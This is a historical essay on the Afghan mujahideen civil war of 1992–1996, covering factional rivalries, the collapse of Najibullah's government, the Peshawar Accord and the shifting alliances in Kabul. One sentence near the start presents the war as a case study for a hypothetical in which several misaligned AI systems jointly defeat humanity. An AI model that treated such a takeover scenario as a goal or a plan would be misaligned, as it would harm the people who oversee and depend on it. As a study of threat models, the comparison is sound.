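# The Afghan mujahideen civil war of 1992–1996 and the problem of victory without a dominant faction

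## The resistance factions and their common enemy, 1978 to early 1992

The Afghan civil war of 1992–1996 was a war among the Islamic resistance parties that had just overthrown the country's communist government. Those parties and their fighters, the mujahideen, had taken up arms in the late 1970s against that government and then against the Soviet army that came to its aid. They took Kabul, the capital, in April 1992 and within days were fighting each other in its streets. They kept fighting, with many changes of alliance, until September 1996, when a newer movement, the Taliban, captured the city, much of which was by then in ruins.

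In 1992, no faction on the winning side was dominant, meaning strong enough to defeat all the others together. A faction here is an armed party or militia with its own leader, troops and supplies. The war is therefore a natural case for studying how likely a long war among the winners is when several armed groups bring down a government and none can defeat the rest. The question also bears on other civil wars, and on the hypothetical case in which several misaligned AI systems (systems whose aims differ from those of the people who built them) defeat humanity together.

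How much the Afghan case can prove depends partly on when the mujahideen began fighting each other. Their victory in 1992 is the likely cause of the civil war if they were at peace with each other until then, but if they were already killing each other while the Soviet army was in the country, it looks more like the victory removed the last restraint on an existing conflict.

### From the coup of 1978 to the Soviet withdrawal

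The People's Democratic Party of Afghanistan, a small Marxist-Leninist party, took power in a coup on 27 April 1978. Its two wings, Khalq and Parcham, had split in 1967 and reunited ten years later under Soviet pressure. Khalq drew mainly on educated rural Pashtuns, whom Afghans have long regarded as the country's largest and most powerful ethnic group, while Parcham had its support in the cities and among several ethnic groups. Like the mujahideen after them, the communists fell out soon after winning, and within months of the coup Khalq was purging Parcham from the government.

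Hafizullah Amin, the strongman of Khalq, then tried to remake the countryside by decree and terror. *Afghanistan*, Gossman's 1991 report for the human rights group Asia Watch, reports some 12,000 executions in a single Kabul prison, which later Afghan governments acknowledged, and perhaps 100,000 deaths in the countryside. Uprisings followed across the country, and mutiny and desertion broke up the army. On 24 December 1979 the Soviet Union began airlifting troops into Kabul. Three days later Soviet soldiers killed Amin and installed Babrak Karmal of Parcham as president.

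The Soviet force grew to some 115,000 men, and the resistance grew with it. The resistance also gained more patrons, the foreign states that arm, pay or shelter a faction. These included Pakistan, the United States, Saudi Arabia, China and Iran. Human Rights Watch's *Blood-Stained Hands* (2005) gives estimates of 6 to 12 billion dollars for military aid to the mujahideen in the 1980s and 36 to 48 billion for Soviet military aid to the government. Gossman cites estimates that by 1988 the war had killed 1.24 million Afghans and driven five million into camps in Pakistan and Iran.

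In 1988 Afghanistan, Pakistan, the United States and the Soviet Union signed accords in Geneva under which the Soviet army would leave by 15 February 1989. The mujahideen took no part in the talks and did not accept the outcome. The accords did not address who should govern Afghanistan afterwards. They called for an end to aid through Pakistan, but the American government reserved the right to arm the mujahideen for as long as the Soviet government armed the Afghan government. The Soviet army left on schedule. The war continued between the mujahideen and President Najibullah, the former secret police chief who had replaced Karmal in 1986, and both sides kept receiving supplies.

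### The factions

Jamiat-e Islami and Hezb-e Islami, the two factions with the longest feud, began as one student movement. Islamist students at Kabul University formed Muslim Youth, which took the name Jamiat-e Islami in 1972, when several professors who had quietly supported it joined. A government crackdown sent many members into exile in Pakistan, where the group split in 1976–77. Burhanuddin Rabbani, a professor of theology, kept Jamiat, and Gulbuddin Hekmatyar, an engineering student, led the breakaway Hezb-e Islami. They split before the communist coup, when there was no Soviet army in Afghanistan to unite against.

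They grew into very different organisations. Jamiat's best-known commander, Ahmad Shah Massoud, built a regional administration in the north-east called the Shura-e Nazar (Supervisory Council of the North), with its own schools, clinics and joint forces. Hekmatyar ran a disciplined party built around a small educated elite and had close ties to Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), Pakistan's military intelligence agency. The ISI controlled much of the delivery of American and Saudi arms, and Hekmatyar received the largest share.

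Religion separated others. Abdul Rasul Sayyaf's Ittehad-e Islami followed the strict Sunni creed of its Saudi funders, under which Shia Islam is heresy. Hezb-e Wahdat recruited from the Hazaras, a mostly Shia people of the central highlands whom the Sunni majority had long treated harshly. Unlike the mujahideen, Abdul Rashid Dostum's men, most of them Uzbeks, guarded three northern provinces for the communist government until Dostum changed sides in 1992. *Afghanistan* (2013), a background paper from Australia's Refugee Review Tribunal, profiles all six factions in the table but describes their strength mostly in words rather than numbers.

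| Faction | Leader | Main base | Region | Patron | Strength before 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamiat-e Islami | Burhanuddin Rabbani; chief commander Ahmad Shah Massoud | Tajiks, with some Uzbeks and Pashtuns | North and north-east; Herat in the west | No main patron; little American aid compared with Hekmatyar | Among the largest and best organised; Massoud coordinated about 130 commanders |
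| Hezb-e Islami | Gulbuddin Hekmatyar | Ghilzai Pashtuns | South-east; headquarters in Peshawar, Pakistan | Pakistan, with American and Saudi arms | One of the three or four major forces |
| Ittehad-e Islami | Abdul Rasul Sayyaf | Sunni Pashtuns, joined by Arab volunteers | Paghman, just west of Kabul | Saudi Arabia | Small; a minor part in the war against the government |
| Hezb-e Wahdat | Abdul Ali Mazari | Shia Hazaras | Central highlands, parts of the north | Iran | The main Shia force, a merger of eight groups in 1989 |
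| Harakat-e Islami | Muhammad Asef Mohseni | Shia, both Hazara and other | Ghazni, Wardak, Kandahar and other provinces | Iran, with a rift in the late 1980s | Smaller than Wahdat, and outside it |
| Dostum's militia (from 1992 the party Junbish) | Abdul Rashid Dostum | Uzbeks and Turkmen | Jowzjan, Faryab and Sar-i Pul in the north | The Kabul government, and through it the Soviet Union, until 1992 | About 20,000 regular and militia soldiers |

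Four more parties had their headquarters in Peshawar, the Pakistani border city from which most of the Sunni resistance worked. Yunus Khales had left Hekmatyar in 1979 and led a second Hezb-e Islami, which was more willing to work with other parties. Muhammad Nabi Muhammadi's Harakat-e Inqilab, a clerical party unrelated to the Shia Harakat in the table, was the largest party in the early 1980s and later lost most of its men to the Taliban. Sibghatullah Mojaddidi and Sayed Ahmad Gailani, both from families of Sufi religious leaders, headed small moderate parties. None of the four was a main contender for Kabul after 1992.

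Because there are so few head counts, the judgement that no faction was dominant has to rest on what happened when one tried to dominate. Hekmatyar had the most weapons. According to Country Studies' *Internecine Violence*, part of the United States Library of Congress's study of Afghanistan, he tried and failed to take control of the tribal fronts around Kandahar. His attacks on Jamiat, which had the most extensive network of commanders, did not break it either.

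### The alliances in Peshawar and Tehran

A negative coalition is an alliance whose members agree on whom to remove but not on what should follow. Gossman describes the Afghan resistance in nearly those terms, writing that Afghans broadly agreed on who the enemies of Islam were but had "no common view of what it requires politically". Hekmatyar wanted a pure Islamic state under a disciplined party. Mojaddidi wanted a traditional Islamic state with a parliament, and Gailani's followers included many who wanted the former king, Zahir Shah, to return from exile in Rome.

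The seven Sunni parties in Peshawar belonged to one alliance, and the Shia parties with offices in Iran had another. The Peshawar alliance's main purpose at first was to distribute American-financed arms, food and supplies more efficiently, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Afghan Rebels' Hopes for Unity Now Rest on a Miracle* (1989). Commanders inside Afghanistan needed a party to get weapons, and refugees who belonged to no party found it much harder to get relief. Commanders and refugees who joined a party for these reasons were not choosing its leader as a future ruler.

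Pakistani policy kept the alliance loose. According to Country Studies' *Pakistan's Policies and Misperceptions*, Pakistani officials opposed an Afghan government in exile because they feared Soviet reprisals. They also made the parties compete for support and discouraged the rise of any single party or real union, which would have depended less on Pakistan. When the Soviet withdrawal began in 1988, the parties announced a provisional government, but it had no captured city to govern from, no prominent leader and no money, and the parties themselves ignored it.

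The American, Pakistani and Saudi governments then pressed the resistance to form an interim government. A shura (council) of several hundred resistance figures met in Rawalpindi to choose one on 10 February 1989, five days before the last Soviet troops left. The Shia parties stayed away because there was no agreement on how many seats they should have. Two days before the council opened, Hezb-e Islami members attacked several thousand supporters of the former king, and the council refused to seat his representatives.

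The Los Angeles Times reported that Sayyaf announced a "newly elected" president and prime minister on Pakistani television while Mojaddidi, at a separate press conference, said the council had not voted. At least 70 delegates, mostly commanders and religious leaders, revolted against the party leaders and demanded to make the choice themselves. Homayoun Shah Assefy, a former diplomat who attended, complained that with the Soviets gone "everyone is trying to distribute the spoils of war among themselves". There was still little to distribute, because Najibullah held Kabul and most of the other cities.

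After heavy pressure from the ISI, and allegedly some Saudi bribes, the council produced the Afghan Interim Government, a cabinet of the seven party leaders, their deputies and a few technocrats. The organisers arranged the voting so that the weakest parties would get the highest posts. Mojaddidi became head of the government, with Sayyaf second. Rivals had little reason to fear a leader without an army, but such a leader could not give orders to Massoud or Hekmatyar. By early 1990, according to Country Studies, the parties were taking little notice of the interim government. Many field commanders and refugees had rejected it from the start as the work of foreign intelligence services.

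### The attack on Jalalabad

The interim government needed territory to be credible, and its foreign backers, above all the ISI, chose to attack Jalalabad, on the road between Kabul and the Pakistani border. The attack began in the first week of March 1989. Many local commanders had opposed it as premature. They had fought as guerrillas for ten years and had little experience of taking a fortified city from a regular army.

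According to Gossman, the groups also failed to coordinate their attacks and held back from helping their rivals. The garrison had reason not to surrender, because extremist mujahideen, some of them Arab volunteers, had massacred people in nearby areas that January. The defenders stopped the attack outside Jalalabad. American officials had expected Najibullah to fall within six to twelve months of the withdrawal, but after the battle that forecast looked much less reliable.

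The failed siege shows that even in the largest joint operation of the period, with the common enemy a few kilometres away, commanders were already weighing how a success would help the group next to them. But this rivalry may not have been decisive, since a united guerrilla army might also have lost to entrenched troops with air support.

### Fighting among the factions before 1992

The longest internal war of the resistance took place in the Hazarajat, the highlands where most Hazaras live. Local uprisings ended the Kabul government's control there in 1979, and a council of traditional leaders under the cleric Sayyid Ali Beheshti took over. It collected taxes, conscripted men for a year at a time and issued passports. Then new Islamist parties arrived with Iranian support. The strongest of them, Nasr and Pasdaran, drove Beheshti's council out of most of the region by 1984, then fought Harakat-e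 Islami and local followers of Hezb-e Islami until the late 1980s.

Iranian officials did not press these groups to merge into Hezb-e Wahdat until 1989. The merger was the one clear success at unification in the period. Nasr, the largest and most influential of the eight groups, supplied nearly all of the new party's leaders, including Mazari. This fits the idea that alliances hold better when one member outweighs the others, but pressure from a shared patron explains the merger equally well. The union was still incomplete. The tribunal's *Afghanistan* records that a Nahzat party commander in the Jaghori district refused to dissolve his force, and that Wahdat's men had to defeat him in 1993.

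The common enemy was gone from the Hazarajat ten years before the Soviet army left the rest of the country, and within a few years the parties there were at war with each other. Similar fighting broke out on a smaller scale in Kunar, on the Pakistani border. Government troops gave up the province in 1988, the victors set up competing councils, and through 1990 Hezb-e Islami fought the followers of Jamil-ur-Rahman, who preached the Saudi form of Islam. Iranians were involved in the Hazarajat and Arab volunteers in Kunar, so the enemy's departure cannot be the whole cause. Still, both conflicts resembled, on a smaller scale, the later one in Kabul.

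Assaults and killings between Jamiat and Hezb-e Islami commanders had become common by the summer of 1989, when the worst incident took place. Massoud had held a five-day meeting in the north-eastern province of Takhar to plan a late-summer campaign. Gunmen from a local Hezb-e Islami command ambushed the participants as they went home through the Farkhar valley. Time's *Afghanistan* (1989) reported 30 dead, seven of them military commanders; Gossman counts more than a dozen top commanders among the victims. A Jamiat spokesman said the ambush could not have happened without Hekmatyar's authorisation. Hezb-e Islami dismissed it as a local feud.

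Massoud struck back and overran several Hezb-e Islami positions. In August a deputy leader of Hezb-e Islami told reporters that three weeks of fighting around Farkhar had killed about 300 people, some 200 of them attackers from Jamiat. These figures, published in the Los Angeles Times in *The World* (1989), come from one of the two sides and may be unreliable. Massoud's men captured the leaders of the ambush, and an Islamic court in Taloqan, Massoud's headquarters, condemned them. *Fundamentalist Afghan Rebels Reported Hanged*, in the Los Angeles Times, had reported the executions by New Year's Day 1990.

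The ambush also disrupted Massoud's plans for an assault on Kabul, and Hekmatyar suspended participation in the interim government when it began to investigate. For some months, the two strongest mujahideen parties did more harm to each other than to Najibullah, who was still in office and receiving Soviet weapons.

Accounts differ on how far back the disunity goes. *Harakat-i Inqilab-i Islami-yi Afghanistan*, from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which counts deaths in organised violence, says that mujahideen unity began to fall apart after the Soviet army left. Human Rights Watch holds that there was never any real unity, since some parties were openly hostile throughout and occasionally fought battles. The evidence favours Human Rights Watch. The split of 1976–77 and the war in the Hazarajat both came well before the withdrawal. UCDP's *Hizb-i Islami-yi Afghanistan* first lists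 the conflict between Hezb-e Islami and Jamiat in 1989, but the programme's counts of such conflicts start in that year, so they cannot show whether the earlier 1980s were quieter. UCDP is probably right that the infighting grew after the withdrawal, when there was more territory to divide and less reason to wait.

The resistance was a negative coalition in that its members agreed on almost nothing about what should follow the war. They agreed on removing the Soviet army, but only loosely on removing the Afghan government. Some commanders made peace with Najibullah, who offered weapons and control of their own districts to anyone who would stop fighting. The most striking exception was Hekmatyar. When the defence minister, Shahnawaz Tanai, a hardline communist from Khalq, tried to overthrow Najibullah in March 1990, Hekmatyar immediately backed the coup. The ISI urged the other parties to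 do the same, but most refused because they regarded Tanai as a war criminal responsible for bombing Herat in 1979. Hekmatyar evidently preferred sharing power with one communist to a victory over all of them that might benefit his rivals.

### Najibullah's survival and the end of Soviet aid

Najibullah put down the coup and stayed in power for two more years. He depended mainly on Soviet aid, but he also exploited his opponents' divisions with some skill. He brought more ministers from outside the party into the government, and in June 1990 the party dropped Marxism from its programme and renamed itself Watan (Homeland). With Soviet soldiers gone, Najibullah could pose as the nation's defender against Pakistani generals and Saudi preachers, and a growing number of people in the cities listened, though sceptically. By mid-1990 the government held little beyond the cities and their surroundings.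 Mujahideen commanders held the rest of the country, along with militias that Najibullah paid but could not control.

The mujahideen made little use of this weakness. In October 1990 American and Pakistani officials encouraged a coordinated offensive in several provinces. Major commanders saw it as a Pakistani plan without an acceptable political aim and refused to join. Many of them met in their own council instead, where they discussed a joint military strategy and a representative government. The offensive had failed by the end of the month. Resistance sources told Gossman that in September the ISI had also planned to make Hekmatyar defence minister of a reorganised interim government, and that American officials blocked the appointment at the last minute.

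The collapse of Soviet power changed the balance. In September 1991 the Soviet and American governments agreed to stop supplying their Afghan clients from 1 January 1992. Najibullah depended on Soviet supplies to pay and equip the army and the northern militias, including Dostum's. The mujahideen lost American aid too, but they had large stocks. In 1991 the CIA was still sending most American aid through Hekmatyar, including Soviet-made tanks that American forces had captured in Iraq.

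*Afghanistan*, Human Rights Watch's review of events in 1991, said the agreement had given new momentum to peace but the conflict was unlikely to end soon. The parties had no plan for sharing power after Najibullah. Hekmatyar was demanding a larger share than the others would concede, and they resented this all the more because they believed they had fought the Soviet army at least as hard, with fewer weapons.

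## April 1992: a victory that gave no faction control

Soviet aid to Najibullah stopped on 1 January 1992, and his government lasted less than four months without it. According to *The Fall of Kabul, April 1992*, from the Library of Congress, factions inside the government pulled it apart while its army was still better equipped than its enemies. No mujahideen army defeated it in battle. Kabul was short of fuel and food after the winter, but the troops had enough supplies to fight on indefinitely. They didn't fight, because their commanders were trying to save themselves by making deals with whichever opponents they could reach. As a result, the army had already broken up when the mujahideen inherited it.

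### The mutiny in the north

The break began among the northern militias. The end of Soviet money forced Najibullah to limit their pay just when, according to *Militarization of Ethnicity*, they were demanding more. They also had a grievance about rank. Dostum said in Moscow as early as July 1990 that the Uzbeks and Turkmens of the north would no longer tolerate Pashtuns in every command, according to Giustozzi's *The ethnicisation of an Afghan faction* (2005).

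In January 1992 Najibullah sent a Pashtun general to bring the northern commanders under control. General Abdul Momim, a Tajik, commanded the 70th Division at Hairatan, the border crossing where Kabul's supply highway began. He and other non-Pashtun generals in the region feared that Najibullah would replace them with Pashtuns, and they rebelled. Dostum, who had the strongest militia in the area, took over the revolt.

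Dostum then reached an agreement with Massoud and with Sayyid Mansor, who led a militia of Ismailis, a Shia minority, in Baghlan province. Commanders of Hezb-e Wahdat joined them. On 19 March, the day after Najibullah announced on television that he would resign, the allies seized Mazar-i-Sharif, the main city of the north. Their coalition covered nine provinces. Rubin (1993), in *Post-Cold War State Disintegration*, writes that it now controlled all the military forces between the former Soviet border and the gates of Kabul. By mid-April the air force command at Bagram, some 70 kilometres north of the capital, had surrendered to Massoud.

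### The United Nations plan

The United Nations had spent the same months preparing a negotiated transfer of power. In May 1991 its Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, had published an outline that called for a transitional authority, a ceasefire, an end to foreign arms and, finally, elections. Because the mujahideen still refused to meet Najibullah's government openly, the new Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, asked every party in January 1992 to send him a list of names for a gathering that would begin choosing an interim government.

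Hezb-e Wahdat and three traditionalist Sunni parties sent lists. The Sunni Islamist parties refused because they suspected a scheme to rob them of victory, and the former king refused because he thought the resistance parties had too much weight. American and Pakistani officials told the UN mediator, Benon Sevan, that they could not press the parties that had refused until Najibullah publicly promised to step down. Najibullah made the promise on 18 March and immediately lost control of his government.

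Rubin's explanation is persuasive. The UN designed its plan for a stalemate, in which neither side could win and both needed a deal. The stalemate ended once the aid stopped and the president promised to leave. Officers and commanders then had more to gain from securing a good position in Kabul than from taking part in a conference.

As the northern revolt spread, the UN shortened its procedure. On 10 April Boutros-Ghali approved a plan for a council of "impartial personalities", chosen from the lists, to take over all of Najibullah's powers and then call a shura to choose an interim government. The main leaders on all sides accepted it under heavy American and Pakistani pressure. A UN plane was to bring the council to Kabul on the night of 15 April and take Najibullah out, while the mujahideen parties stayed outside the city.

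The council would have had no soldiers. In some other countries emerging from Cold War conflicts, the Security Council had sent troops or administrators to oversee disarmament and elections. For Afghanistan, the General Assembly had only asked the Secretary-General to use his good offices. The American and Soviet governments had agreed to try to remove the most sophisticated weapons, but nobody had arranged to disarm or merge the various armies. The planners expected commanders to obey the interim government because it would be the only remaining source of foreign money. Rubin quotes a former member of the communist party's central committee who called the plan "a joke" because the proposed rulers "did not command any military forces".

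The plan failed on the day it was due to take effect. Rabbani, whose troops seemed about to take Kabul with Dostum's help, began to waver, and another mujahideen official suggested that the parties form their own government. The UN asked for a list of its members, but the parties could not agree on one that day. Sevan flew to Kabul without the council. By then the northern coalition had flown 750 to 1,000 soldiers to Kabul airport, where they stopped Najibullah from leaving. He took refuge in the UN compound and stayed there until the Taliban killed him in 1996.

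Accounts differ on who stopped Najibullah. The Los Angeles Times, in *Afghan Leader Forced Out by Army, Rebels*, named militiamen loyal to Massoud and reported that four of the government's top generals had apparently gone over to him. Human Rights Watch (1993) blamed members of Najibullah's own party who had allied with the rebels. The Library of Congress named Dostum's troops, under a brother of the former president Babrak Karmal, and dated the event to 17 April, a day or two later than the others. These versions are compatible if, as seems likely, Parchami officials, Dostum's militia and Jamiat were acting together. The Parchamis acted partly out of revenge, since Karmal's removal had split their wing of the party.

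### The race into Kabul

The Parchami rebels who now ran the capital secretly invited Massoud to enter it as head of state, reportedly because they hoped to govern through him. Massoud declined and stayed north of the city. He asked the party leaders in Peshawar to agree on a government quickly, but they argued for ten days.

Hekmatyar used those days to move fighters into Kabul. Pashtun officers let them in unarmed, and interior ministry officials gave them weapons once they were inside. His regular troops crossed from Pakistan and took up positions within artillery range of the city. Meanwhile, non-Pashtun Parchamis, with help from the Iranian embassy, armed Shia fighters who already lived in Kabul.

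Human Rights Watch found a clear ethnic pattern in these defections. Pashtun officials and police in the interior ministry, most of them from Khalq, turned to Hekmatyar. Tajik officers, most of them from Parcham, turned to Massoud, and Uzbeks and Turkmens turned to Dostum. Earlier ties also mattered. Massoud and Hekmatyar had both courted officers for some time, and Khalqi officers had already fought on Hekmatyar's side in the failed coup of 1990.

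Massoud and Dostum sent their men into Kabul when Hekmatyar seemed about to take it. Human Rights Watch dates their entry to 24 April, and other accounts to the 25th or 26th. Their forces drove Hekmatyar's Hezb-e Islami out of the interior ministry and the presidential palace in about two days of hard fighting. By 27 April Hekmatyar's main force was south of the city but could still shell it. Fighters from Ittehad-e Islami, Hezb-e Wahdat and Harakat-e Islami had also entered Kabul, and some groups were looting. Most of the city was still intact. On 28 April a mujahideen government under Mojaddedi formally took power.

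### What kind of victory it was

In comparisons of civil wars, victory means the end of a government as a fighting side. Its leader has lost office, its opponents hold the capital, and no army still fights for it. All of this was true of Najibullah's government by 28 April 1992. Some Parchami generals had declared themselves an interim government after his fall, but only to hand over power.

A dominant faction is one strong enough to defeat all the other winners together. If an alliance's strength is the sum of its members' strengths, a dominant faction needs more than half of the winning side's total fighting power. A faction with 40 per cent of the total may be twice as strong as any rival and still lose to all of them combined.

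A victory is fragmented when a government falls to several armed groups and none of them then holds a monopoly of force. A dominant faction may still exist after such a victory, if one group is able to beat all the others but has not yet done so. The others then have good reason to disarm on its terms. April 1992 matters for the general argument because Afghanistan had neither a monopoly of force nor a faction that could impose one.

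No faction gained sole control. According to the United Nations survey of Afghan war crimes published by Every Casualty (2025), the northern coalition took the main government institutions, while other mujahideen and militia forces, mostly Pashtun, took various neighbourhoods. The Library of Congress' *Mujahidin Attempts to Govern, 1992-95* describes Kabul by the summer as separate armed camps, with the fighters of each living among their own ethnic group. Human Rights Watch wrote that the new government had no authority outside the capital.

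It is harder to judge whether any faction was dominant, because head counts are still scarce. Rubin, Human Rights Watch and Giustozzi provide enough information to piece together the positions of the five factions that mattered most in Kabul.

| Faction | Kabul, end of April 1992 | Rest of the country | Troops | Heavy weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamiat-e Islami (Massoud) | Most ministries and the airport, jointly with Dostum | North-east, the plain north of Kabul, Herat | The largest mujahideen force | Bagram air base and its aircraft |
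| Dostum's militia | Ministries and airport, jointly with Massoud | Mazar-i-Sharif and much of the north | The most powerful unit of the old army, about 20,000 men before 1992 | The depots at Hairatan; equipment of the northern divisions |
| Hezb-e Islami (Hekmatyar) | Driven out, but within artillery range to the south | Commanders in many provinces, mainly Pashtun areas | A conventional army recruited in refugee camps | Its own stockpile of foreign arms; later some Scud missiles |
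| Hezb-e Wahdat | Neighbourhoods in the west | Central highlands, parts of the north | The main Shia force | Arms from Parchami officials; rockets in use by May |
| Ittehad-e Islami | Neighbourhoods in the west | Paghman, just outside Kabul | Small, but joined by some Pashtun officials | Rockets in use by May |

The fighting of late April is better evidence of the balance of power than any inventory of forces. Hekmatyar was clearly not dominant, since Massoud and Dostum drove him out of the city in about two days even though he had inside help. Massoud won, but he needed Dostum's troops at the airport and in the streets. Even together they did not destroy Hekmatyar's army, which was firing rockets into Kabul by early May. The evidence on Dostum is thinner because he did not try to take the capital for himself in 1992. When he turned on Massoud in 1994, he failed to take Kabul even with Hekmatyar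 as an ally.

Massoud and Dostum led separate factions, each with its own chain of command. Together they were stronger and better placed than Hekmatyar, and possibly stronger than everyone else combined, but their coalition could have dominated only while both men wanted it to. Giustozzi describes how Massoud saw Dostum's claim to a share of power as a threat to his own plans to control as much of the country as possible.

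### How the factions divided the state's arsenal

The government still had plenty of weapons. *My Years in Kabul*, a memoir published by ICWA, an Indian foreign policy institute, describes a working air force, tanks, trucks and large stocks of Scud-B missiles, which together had protected the capital after the Soviet withdrawal. If a single army had captured Kabul, or if the general staff had surrendered as a body, most of these weapons might have passed to one faction.

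Each part of the government's military went to whichever faction had a deal with the officers in charge of it or was nearest. Massoud gained the air base at Bagram, and his men took over tanks and guns that government troops had left in their trenches around Kabul. Dostum kept the huge stocks at Hairatan and used them to reward commanders who followed him. In the north, as Giustozzi explains in *The Demodernisation of an Army*, remnants of the regular army became a factional army that at first still looked much like the old one. Hekmatyar, already well supplied from abroad, seized some of the Scuds.

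The skilled men scattered too. Jalali, a former Afghan army colonel who became a military planner for the resistance, writes in *Rebuilding Afghanistan's National Army* (2002) that fragments of the army either disappeared or joined the warring factions, whose armed groups often felt free to change sides. Thousands of soldiers and police joined the militias or the forces Massoud led for the new government, and others went home. A faction that gained a tank battalion this way often gained its crews and officers as well, so it could use the battalion at once.

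Outside Kabul, army commanders and governors handed their posts to local resistance commanders and notables, often by prior arrangement. The new councils usually included officials of the old government. According to the Library of Congress, these handovers were generally amicable, and most of the local arrangements still held in mid-1995. This weakens the simple claim that fragmentation leads to war, because the provinces were as fragmented as the capital but mostly saw less fighting. One likely reason is that a provincial council could govern its own district regardless of who ruled the next one, while in Kabul several factions wanted the same ministries.

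Regional councils held all the major customs posts, which had been the state's main source of revenue, and kept the money. As a result, the ministers in Kabul could not buy the loyalty of commanders they were too weak to defeat.

### The Peshawar Accord

While their troops raced for Kabul, the party leaders in Peshawar agreed on how to share the government. The text of the *Peshawar Accord* (1992), available in the peace agreement database PA-X, has twelve short articles and is dated 24 April. Human Rights Watch and Rubin date the agreement to 26 April, so the leaders either settled the last details or announced the deal after the fighting in Kabul had begun.

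A 51-member body under Mojaddedi was to go to Afghanistan and take power from the rulers of Kabul "without any terms and conditions". Mojaddedi would be president for two months. Rabbani would then be president for four months and head a Leadership Council, while Mojaddedi's body stayed on as an interim Islamic Council. Article 3 reads, in full, "The above mentioned period will not be extended even by a day."

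The parties divided the main offices among themselves. Hezb-e Islami received the post of prime minister and Jamiat the defence ministry. Three parties each received a deputy prime minister and a ministry: the interior for Sayyaf's Ittehad, education for Khales's party and foreign affairs for Gailani's. Muhammadi's Harakat-e Inqilab received the Supreme Court. The Leadership Council was to find ministries later for Hezb-e Wahdat, two smaller groups and "other brothers". Party leaders would choose the ministers from the "second grade" of their parties, which kept the leaders out of the cabinet.

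The accord gave Hekmatyar's party the second-highest office in the state, so Human Rights Watch goes too far in writing that the accord left him "entirely sidelined". But it did not let him hold the office himself, and it placed the army under Jamiat, his oldest enemy.

The plan for the period after the first six months was vague. The Islamic Council was to make a "unanimous decision" about a transitional government that would last two years. According to Rubin and Human Rights Watch, a shura was to choose a government for 18 months, with elections at the end. The 18 months are consistent with the agreement's text if the two years include the first six months, but the text mentions neither a shura nor elections. The arrangements after October 1992 therefore depended either on unanimity among leaders who had rarely agreed or on an unwritten understanding between them.

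### The accord as a contract

An agreement between armed rivals can work only if it binds the people who have the weapons. This one did not mention Dostum or his movement, although his troops were then holding the airport and fighting for the ministries. When his delegates came to Kabul to join the talks, they were told that the Movement of the North was not a political party and so had no right to take part. Giustozzi adds that the mujahideen leaders disliked dealing with former communist officers and expected the northern alliance to fall apart. Dostum responded by founding a party, Junbish, which held its first congress on 1 June 1992.

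The Shia parties did little better. Hezb-e Wahdat was promised ministries, but no specific ones, and the text does not mention Mohseni's Harakat-e Islami. Wahdat received two cabinet seats only later in the year, after its men had begun fighting Ittehad in west Kabul.

Hekmatyar's position was the most damaging. He rejected the government's authority from the start, whether or not he had agreed to the accord. Human Rights Watch reported in 1993 that all the major Sunni leaders had agreed to it, but later wrote that most had. PA-X lists no signatories, only the parties and persons mentioned in the text. Hezb-e Islami filled the premiership in July with one of its commanders, Abdul Sabur Farid, but shelled Kabul for several weeks while he held the post. Rabbani dismissed him in August because of Hekmatyar's bombardment.

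The accord also did not require anyone to disarm. PA-X's coders found no provisions on armed forces, rebel and opposition forces, security guarantees or sharing military power. *The Peshawar Accord, April 25, 1992*, from the Library of Congress, points out that the leaders also did not consider dissolving their parties now that the war against the communists was over. The defence ministry could have been the start of a national army, but Jamiat controlled it, and it mainly gave Massoud an official title for the force he already had. His rivals had no reason to put their own men under the ministry.

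No outsider had agreed to enforce the terms either. PA-X records no enforcement mechanism, international force or UN signature. If a president stayed too long or a party refused to obey, the other parties could accept it or fight. Whether the parties kept each promise in the accord therefore depended on the balance of forces when it fell due. Theorists of war call this a commitment problem.

The accord produced one peaceful transfer of power, on 28 June, when Mojaddedi handed the presidency to Rabbani on schedule. Mojaddedi had little choice, because his party was small and Rabbani's troops held much of the capital. Within a week Hekmatyar launched an all-out attack on Kabul.

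Rabbani's term ran out on 28 October. By then he had an army in the city, and the Leadership Council, which he headed, voted to extend his term by 45 days, although Article 3 of the accord forbade any extension. The practical excuse was that summer bombardment had driven half a million people out of Kabul and a national assembly was hard to arrange. But the accord had no procedure for a delay.

The extension expired in mid-December, but the shura did not meet until the 29th. It had 1,335 members, all men. More than a tenth came from Dostum's Uzbeks, and most of the others belonged to Jamiat. The other mujahideen parties generally boycotted it and accused Rabbani of rigging it. The shura elected him president, and fighting soon resumed in and around Kabul. Hekmatyar had been shelling the city since May, so Rabbani's breach of the accord did not start the war, but it gave the parties that had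 so far kept to the agreement a reason to abandon it. The accord had made Rabbani president for four months, but he held the office in Kabul for more than four years, until the Taliban drove his government out.

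## Who fought whom in Kabul, 1992 to 1995

Rabbani stayed in office because Massoud's troops held most of Kabul, and for three years no alliance of rivals could drive them out. The alliances kept changing, but Massoud and Hekmatyar remained enemies throughout, as did Ittehad and Wahdat. In *The Afghan Intra-Mujahedin War, 1992–1998*, Christia (2012) used interviews with former commanders, wartime declarations and maps of territory to trace how factions switched sides, and concluded that these shifts did more than the fighting to decide the war's major outcomes.

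The table divides the war in Kabul into seven phases. The camps are approximate, because factions often fought without their nominal allies and sometimes against them.

| Phase | Government side | Opposing side | What had just changed in relative strength | Ground that moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–May 1992 | Massoud, Dostum, Wahdat | Hekmatyar | Massoud and Dostum had brought more troops into the city than Hekmatyar | Hekmatyar lost the centre and kept the southern outskirts |
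| June–November 1992 | Massoud and Dostum; in name also Wahdat and Ittehad, which were fighting each other | Hekmatyar | Hekmatyar had dug in to the south, but had no major ally | Single buildings and neighbourhoods in the west; almost nothing in the south |
| December 1992–early March 1993 | Massoud, Ittehad; Dostum loosely | Hekmatyar, Wahdat | Wahdat's change of side gave Hekmatyar an ally inside the city | Wahdat lost the Afshar district in February |
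| March–December 1993 | Massoud, Ittehad, Harakat-e Islami; Dostum loosely | Hekmatyar, Wahdat | Some of Harakat's men and some former army units defected to the opposition | The government lost ground around Darulaman in the spring; little moved afterwards |
| January–June 1994 | Massoud, Ittehad, Harakat-e Islami | Hekmatyar, Wahdat, Dostum | Dostum took his aircraft, guns and positions in the city over to the opposition | The opposition held parts of the centre until Massoud's counterattack in June |
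| July 1994–mid-February 1995 | Massoud, Ittehad, Harakat-e Islami | Hekmatyar, Wahdat, Dostum | Dostum had lost his strongholds in Kabul; from late 1994 the Taliban were advancing from the south | Little, until Hekmatyar abandoned his headquarters |
| Mid-February–March 1995 | Massoud, joined by part of Wahdat | The rest of Wahdat, the Taliban | Hekmatyar's flight left Wahdat without an ally | Massoud took west Kabul, and so held the whole city |

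### Hekmatyar outside the city

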